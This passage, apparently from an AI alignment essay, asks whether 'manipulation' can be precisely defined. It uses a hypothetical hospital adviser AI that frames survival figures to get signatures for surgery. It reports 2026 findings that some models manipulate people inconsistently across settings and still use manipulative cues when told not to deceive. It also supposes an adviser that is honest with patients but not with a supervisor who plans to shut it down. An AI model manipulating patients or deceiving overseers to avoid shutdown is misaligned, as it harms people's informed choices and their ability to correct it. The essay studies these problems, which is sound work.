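Byrnes also suggests why the definitions fail. He thinks people intuitively treat a person's will as the ultimate source of her actions, with no causes behind it. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. But every decision has earlier causes, including biology and upbringing, so nothing real corresponds to an uncaused will.

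According to Byrnes, the concept of manipulation weakens as a system gets better at modelling people. A system that could predict how each sentence would affect a patient might see her as we see a pile of rocks that someone is balancing, which responds to pushes and has no will to respect. He compares this to the intuition that the moon follows us at night, which a NASA engineer ignores when using physics to plan a spacecraft's route. A system that planned conversations using an accurate model of the mind might ignore its intuitive concept of manipulation in the same way.

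Many accounts of autonomy don't require an uncaused will, though. A patient's choice can meet all of Faden and Beauchamp's conditions even if its causes go back to before her birth. The reflection that procedural accounts require can have causes too. One commenter describes deception without mentioning free will: someone says something that predictably gives another person false beliefs, and that person then acts in a way that serves the speaker's preferences.

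Explaining still differs from manipulating when the speaker can accurately predict how the listener will respond. A good teacher may know exactly which example will make a pupil see the point. The difference depends partly on how the outcome would change if the facts were different. If the survival figures for surgery and radiation were swapped, an honest explanation would probably lead a patient with the same priorities to the other treatment. An adviser determined to get a signature for surgery would frame the new figures to favour surgery anyway. A system with a better model of people could make this comparison more accurately than we can.

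The philosopher Turner describes critics of experimental philosophy who say that asking people about free will shows only what they think it is, just as asking them about simultaneity wouldn't test the theory of relativity. Arbital recommends that someone who values heat, and learns that heat isn't a basic ingredient of the universe, should switch to valuing disordered kinetic energy, and it treats free will similarly. Byrnes accepts that people can replace a confused concept with a well-defined one that overlaps with it. He says the free-will argument is meant to make us open to the possibility that "manipulation" has no precise definition, and that his main support for this is his review of the candidate definitions.

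So the argument about free will doesn't show that the concept must fail. But the patient whose priorities changed over months of true stories is still a problem for accounts that don't rely on an uncaused will. Imagining different figures doesn't help, because she would respond properly to them, given her new priorities. To say what went wrong, we have to judge how someone's values ought to change, which is the difficulty Byrnes began with.

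### Might intelligent systems need the concept themselves?

Wentworth thinks there may be a precise concept of non-manipulation that nobody has found yet. He argues that general intelligence probably works by breaking problems into smaller ones and giving each to a part of the system. One part could often do its own job better by taking over the others. If the parts did this, they would keep overwriting each other's goals and the system couldn't solve complicated problems. A working general intelligence must therefore have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other, and the same solution might apply between an AI and a person. Wentworth admits that his argument doesn't identify the solution.

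Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. Someone who needs to dry a wool sweater before going out doesn't shrink it in a very hot dryer and then decide not to care, because her wish to look nice stays at the back of her mind while she thinks about drying it. Wentworth replies that people do sometimes get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Whatever the explanation, people plan around their future selves without manipulating them. Another commenter observes that someone who needs to buy food may set a reminder but won't make herself vomit so that she'll be hungrier at the shop.

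Even if Wentworth is right about the parts of a mind, the solution may not transfer to people. The parts serve a goal that the whole system already has, so there is something definite to protect, but a supervisor may not yet know what she wants in the long run. Byrnes raises this objection to the idea that an AI could learn not to manipulate people by learning to protect itself. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips can easily identify what would corrupt that goal, but people are still working out what they want and need to leave room for advice that changes their minds.

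### What could help without a definition

In *How much can value learning be disentangled*, Armstrong suggests banning certain extreme practices and also bringing the system's values closer to people's. A system with roughly our goals has less reason to manipulate us. He thinks combining the two might work, perhaps with physical limits on what the system can do.

The hospital could start bringing values closer by changing how it rewards the adviser. Rewarding signatures gives the adviser a reason to look for any tactic that the ban doesn't cover. Rewarding patients' understanding of both treatments would usually make frightening them less useful. A commenter on Armstrong's post also recommends copying computer security, where permitting only listed actions is usually safer than forbidding listed ones. The hospital could approve particular ways to explain the figures and have the adviser refer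 any other conversation to a doctor. That would make the adviser safer but less helpful to patients with unusual questions.

Giving a system all of people's values may be unrealistic. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) argues that alignment runs into basic complexity limits when there are too many objectives, even for agents with unlimited computing power, and proposes a small set of values aimed at corrigibility. A short list is easier to specify, but if it includes "don't manipulate people", that item is still complex to specify.

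These remedies also depend on whether values that a system learns in training carry over to new situations, and the 2026 results on manipulation give some reason for doubt. Zaman and colleagues found almost no link between how much a model manipulated people in one setting and how much it did so in another, and Google DeepMind's model still used some manipulative cues when it was instructed not to deceive anyone. Neither study trained a model not to manipulate people in one setting and then tested it in others, so they don't show how far such training would carry over.

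A hospital could test this. It could train its adviser to be honest in conversations about surgery, then see how it behaves when it asks patients for their data, when a patient wants to stop dialysis, and when a supervisor says she is about to shut it down. If the adviser was honest with the patients but not with the supervisor, the hospital might trust its explanations of treatments, but shouldn't let it take part in decisions about whether to keep using it.
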